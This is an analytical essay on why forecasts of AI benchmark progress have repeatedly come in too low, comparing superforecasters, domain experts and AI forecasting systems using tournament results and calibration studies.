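Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. He adds that AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, have also underestimated AI progress. This is weak evidence against explanations based purely on human intuition, although the systems were trained on human writing and may reproduce the same habits.

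Alexander reports that some experts see no problem at all. There is a reasonable case for that view, because a good forecast can be too low. Suppose a forecaster in April 2026 gave equal chances to METR's long-run trend and its faster trend since 2023. The horizon at the end of the year would be 3.7 hours on the first trend and 5.8 hours on the second, so a sensible median would be around 4.7 hours. If the faster trend continues, that median will be too low, even though the forecaster made no mistake. Forecasts on dozens of AI questions can then miss in the same direction for the same reason.

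This works well for one surprise but less well for a series of them. Forecasters can take each surprise into account in their next forecast, so if they are well calibrated, their forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. The forecasts from Hypermind in 2021, the XPT in 2022 and LEAP in 2025 were all too low on leading mathematics benchmarks. If each result had a one-in-five chance of landing that high, three in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, even if every question within a contest depended on a single trend.

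The true figure is higher, because people remember these contests partly for their misses. Metaculus slightly overestimated the 2023 MATH score, and AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025. These successes make it unlikely that forecasting methods fail on AI benchmarks in general. They also make it harder to blame the repeated low forecasts on bad luck, since other people used much the same public information.

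## Whether subject knowledge explains the gap

The habit of expecting slow change only partly explains the low AI forecasts. The people whose forecasts were closer may also have known more about AI. Knowing the latest results does help a great deal in forecasting benchmark scores, but expertise in a subject has seldom made people much better at predicting it.

### What a specialist might know

Some useful facts about AI aren't public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two months before the XPT closed, and one participant learned its MMLU score early enough to skip the MMLU question. Few experts have such knowledge, though. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts work for the leading AI companies. Even if all 20 knew about an unreleased result and raised their forecasts, the panel's median would only move to about the 53rd percentile of the other experts' forecasts.

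Specialists also know how models improve. In 2022 Steinhardt's group could list likely improvements to Minerva, which a generalist would have struggled to do. But the group got the same forecast by extending the trend at a slower pace, and anyone with a reason to choose that pace could have done the calculation.

Subject knowledge also includes knowledge of the benchmarks themselves, such as how fast scores usually rise in the middle of the range and how many questions have faulty answers. AI Digest's respondents discussed this for SWE-bench Verified and still forecast too high a score.

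The value of news is easier to show. Respondents who answered after OpenAI announced o3 gave a median FrontierMath forecast about 40 points higher than earlier respondents did, although both groups already followed AI closely.

### Experts against generalists in politics

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces Tetlock's interest in experts to the 1980s, when respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it.

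Tetlock asked experts about their own specialties and about other subjects, and they were hardly more accurate on their specialties. They were more accurate than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but less accurate than simple extrapolation, on both kinds of question. So some knowledge helped, but further knowledge soon added little. A superforecaster who spends a few hours reading about AI may be in a similar position to Tetlock's experts outside their specialties. The analogy is imperfect because there are measured trends for AI benchmarks, but there were none for most of Tetlock's political questions.

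A better-known comparison is with intelligence analysts. During the IARPA tournament, US intelligence staff traded on a classified prediction market that covered some of the same questions. Goldstein and colleagues (2015) found that the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts was more accurate than that market. The popular version of this result is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than analysts with access to secrets.

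In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence and found it weaker than claimed. (Yagudin belongs to the Samotsvety group, so he had no obvious reason to play down generalists.) The two sides used different methods as well as different people. The project combined its volunteers' forecasts with a tuned algorithm, while the analysts' forecast was the price on a market that seems to have had little trading. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market.

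Experiments within the project support this objection. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to give probabilities in polls or to trade on markets, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The best polls, combined with the best algorithms, were often at least as accurate as the markets. Some of the lead over the analysts might therefore have appeared even if the same people had made both sets of forecasts.

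A tie would still be some evidence against the idea that subject knowledge explains the gap, since the analysts had classified reports and worked on these subjects full time, but it wouldn't be evidence that generalists are better.

Results from other fields are similar. Superforecasters were more accurate than virologists about what novices could do in a laboratory, and more accurate than the XPT's experts about hydrogen and carbon capture. But British experts forecast COVID-19 fatality rates much better than the public did, possibly because they knew of early estimates. In LEAP, computer scientists and economists made similar forecasts.

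### Belief or knowledge?

The XPT's AI experts gave more probability than superforecasters to the progress that took place. They may have understood language models better. The gap could also be a selection effect, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to work on AI risk and to join a long study about it. If so, the experts' forecasts would have looked more accurate when progress was fast, whatever they knew about the subject.

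There are some signs of this kind of selection, such as the ties many of the XPT's experts had to effective altruism. The December 2024 survey of AI researchers that Todd cites was a better sample of the field. Their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, while LEAP's experts, most of whom were not computer scientists, gave a 60% chance by 2040. The researchers answered about eight months earlier, and perhaps more hastily, but if knowledge of AI led people to predict early dates, it would be strange for the researchers' dates to be so late.

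Belief and knowledge lead to different errors, so researchers could tell them apart with enough questions. Belief raises every forecast, while knowledge should also help people predict which benchmarks will improve most. Suppose that scores on three benchmarks rise by 5, 20 and 50 points over a year, and that two people had made these forecasts:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Average gain | Average error |
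|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 5 | 20 | 50 | 25 | |
| Believer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Informed but cautious | 2 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 11 |

The believer got the overall pace exactly right without knowing anything about the individual benchmarks. The informed person's forecasts were all too low, but they were closer on average and in the right order. Comparing the two only on whether they underestimated AI would favor the believer.

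The XPT's four AI questions can't separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of a general belief in fast AI progress, because progress was faster than expected on all four. Questions on which progress was slower than expected would help more, because people with that belief should do badly on them.

The AI Digest survey provides a partial check. Its most bullish respondents were no more accurate than the others, so believing in fast progress did not by itself make people good at forecasting benchmarks in 2025. That belief would have helped more in a year when nearly everyone's forecasts were too low.

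A randomized trial would be an even cleaner test. Researchers could give half of a group of superforecasters a briefing from AI specialists on current trends, expected releases and the flaws in each benchmark, and give the other half no briefing. If knowledge explains the gap, the briefed half should forecast about as well as the experts. If the briefing simply raised all their forecasts, they would do better in years of fast AI progress and worse in slow years.

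The XPT came close to this by putting superforecasters and experts in the same teams, and neither group changed the other's long-run views much. But arguing with an expert who may hold unusual opinions differs from receiving a list of facts, and the teams had many subjects besides AI to discuss.

### AI systems as a test

AI forecasting systems are trained on far more writing about AI than any superforecaster could read. If general forecasting skill and knowledge of AI were enough, these systems should be good at forecasting AI progress.

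AI models' general forecasting skill is now high. According to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), earlier researchers tested models on questions whose answers were already known, about events after the models' training data ended. ForecastBench instead uses questions about events that have not happened yet. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

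In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap as large as the one observed would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the data questions.

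Metaculus compares bots with ten of its professional forecasters, who are experienced generalists but not necessarily Good Judgment superforecasters. In spring 2026 there were 173 bots and 297 scored questions, Metaculus reports. The contests score a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. Zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won. These are the results from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

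| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

(The last interval is a calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935.)

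The summer result is the closest yet, but it is less precise than the spring one, and the professionals' true lead could be several points. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make such agents, and he describes these results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

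Good Judgment objects to ForecastBench's 2024 human score and also criticizes the questions in *Not So Fast*. One "market" question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is a matter of sports statistics rather than geopolitical judgment. The company added that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest by a large margin. That matched most results up to mid-2025, but in September Metaculus published the spring result, in which the lead had almost disappeared.

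Another objection is that AI systems may copy the market. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market. In September 2025, they were 100% sure of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. This made little difference to the score on one question, since a 92% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens, but regularly improving on the market would add up over many questions.

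AI systems also seem to have underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, they have done so every year, as have top human forecasters, and the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem in 2026 came partly from them. De Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI agents is research, since an agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Their underestimates therefore count against the idea that superforecasters went wrong simply because they had read too little about AI.

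The test has other weaknesses besides the chance that AI systems copy human habits. Their training data ends months before they forecast, and although they can search the web, they may give too little weight to news that contradicts what they learned in training. They also lack access to unreleased results. We can therefore learn something from their errors about knowledge of published research, but very little about what people inside AI companies know.

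AI systems' forecasting skill can also fail to carry over from one type of question to another. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested these systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

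### Knowing how, but not whether or when

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tests knowledge and forecasting separately. The researchers collected 4,760 scientific advances from eight disciplines and used them to write 17,429 questions for six AI models. For some questions, the models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, and these included both real advances and altered versions that had not happened. For others, they had to predict which of four methods would achieve an advance, or when it would appear.

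GPT-5.4 chose the right method 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss and worse than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". The other models were also close to chance. LLaMA 3.3 was the worst at choosing methods but the best at predicting dates.

For 500 of the advances, the researchers also let the models search for information from before their training data ended. This improved the forecasts, so part of the problem was missing knowledge. The models did substantially better still when they could search without restriction, but those searches could turn up the answer itself.

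Every model also predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Some of this error, which resembles the one people make about AI, was inevitable because the questions covered only advances that had already appeared by March 2026. As with the XPT's Olympiad question, that selection includes events that came early and leaves out those still to come.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes this problem in general. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years. After two years, perhaps six have happened, and none can have resolved "no". Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that every event given a 30% chance happened. Only 35 of the 2,018 Metaculus events in the study's data had resolved early and were still not due when the researchers collected the data, but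 including them visibly changed the site's calibration.

Wu and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about "whether" than about "when". They also concern machines, and most of the questions were far more specific than those in forecasting tournaments. The closest parallel for people is the virologists' poor forecasts of the laboratory trial.

### Do crowds underrate technology?

A study of a million forecasts in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that forecasters tended to overrate technology, so a general tendency to underrate it does not seem to explain the AI misses. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University used ten years of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold.

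The crowds were well calibrated overall, as Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. But they overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it for events involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, found good calibration soon after questions opened, when information was scarce, so the overall result doesn't depend on last-minute forecasts.

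Scoring only resolved questions makes forecasts look too low, so it can't explain why the technology forecasts looked too high. The crowds seem to have expected more technological events than took place.

That makes it less likely that people underestimated AI benchmarks because crowds always underrate technology. But it doesn't show that crowds overestimate AI capabilities. A technology category can include product launches and company deadlines as well as test scores, and launches often slip. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power. An average across all technology questions would hide that difference.

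A bias can also be specific to a platform rather than a subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that trade size was related to calibration in Kalshi's political markets, but the relationship did not hold up on Polymarket after adjusting for correlation between trades in the same market. Few users of these platforms are superforecasters or domain experts, so the million forecasts are evidence about crowds in general.

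### Combining experts and generalists

If neither superforecasters nor subject experts are reliably better, it makes sense to combine their forecasts, but there is little direct evidence on how well this works. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, still lists as an open research question whether adding expert knowledge would improve superforecasters' predictions.

The best evidence comes from COVID-19 in Britain, where experts and non-experts forecast better together than either did alone. On most of the technology questions, the benefit would have been smaller. Averaging helps most when the result falls between the two groups' forecasts, so that one error offsets the other. Superforecasters said green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts said $3.50, and the result was $7.50. The squared errors are

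(7.5 − 4.5)² = 9 and (7.5 − 3.5)² = 16

which average 12.5. The midpoint of the two forecasts, $4.00, has a squared error of 12.25. That is only slightly better than the average of the two, and worse than the superforecasters' forecast alone.

The same problem occurred with carbon capture and the laboratory trial, where the results were lower than both groups' medians, and with the XPT's AI benchmarks, where they were higher. In each case, the midpoint would have been less accurate than the better group's forecast. But nobody could be sure in 2022 that experts would be closer on AI and superforecasters closer on hydrogen, and the midpoint would always have been more accurate than the worse group's forecast.

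Experts could tell superforecasters which results are recent, which trends are well measured and which benchmarks are nearly solved, and leave the forecasting to them. This would use what experts are most likely to know, and the forecasts would be less affected if people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer.

The accuracy of an average also depends on which forecasters go into it. In the summer Metaculus contest, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below them.
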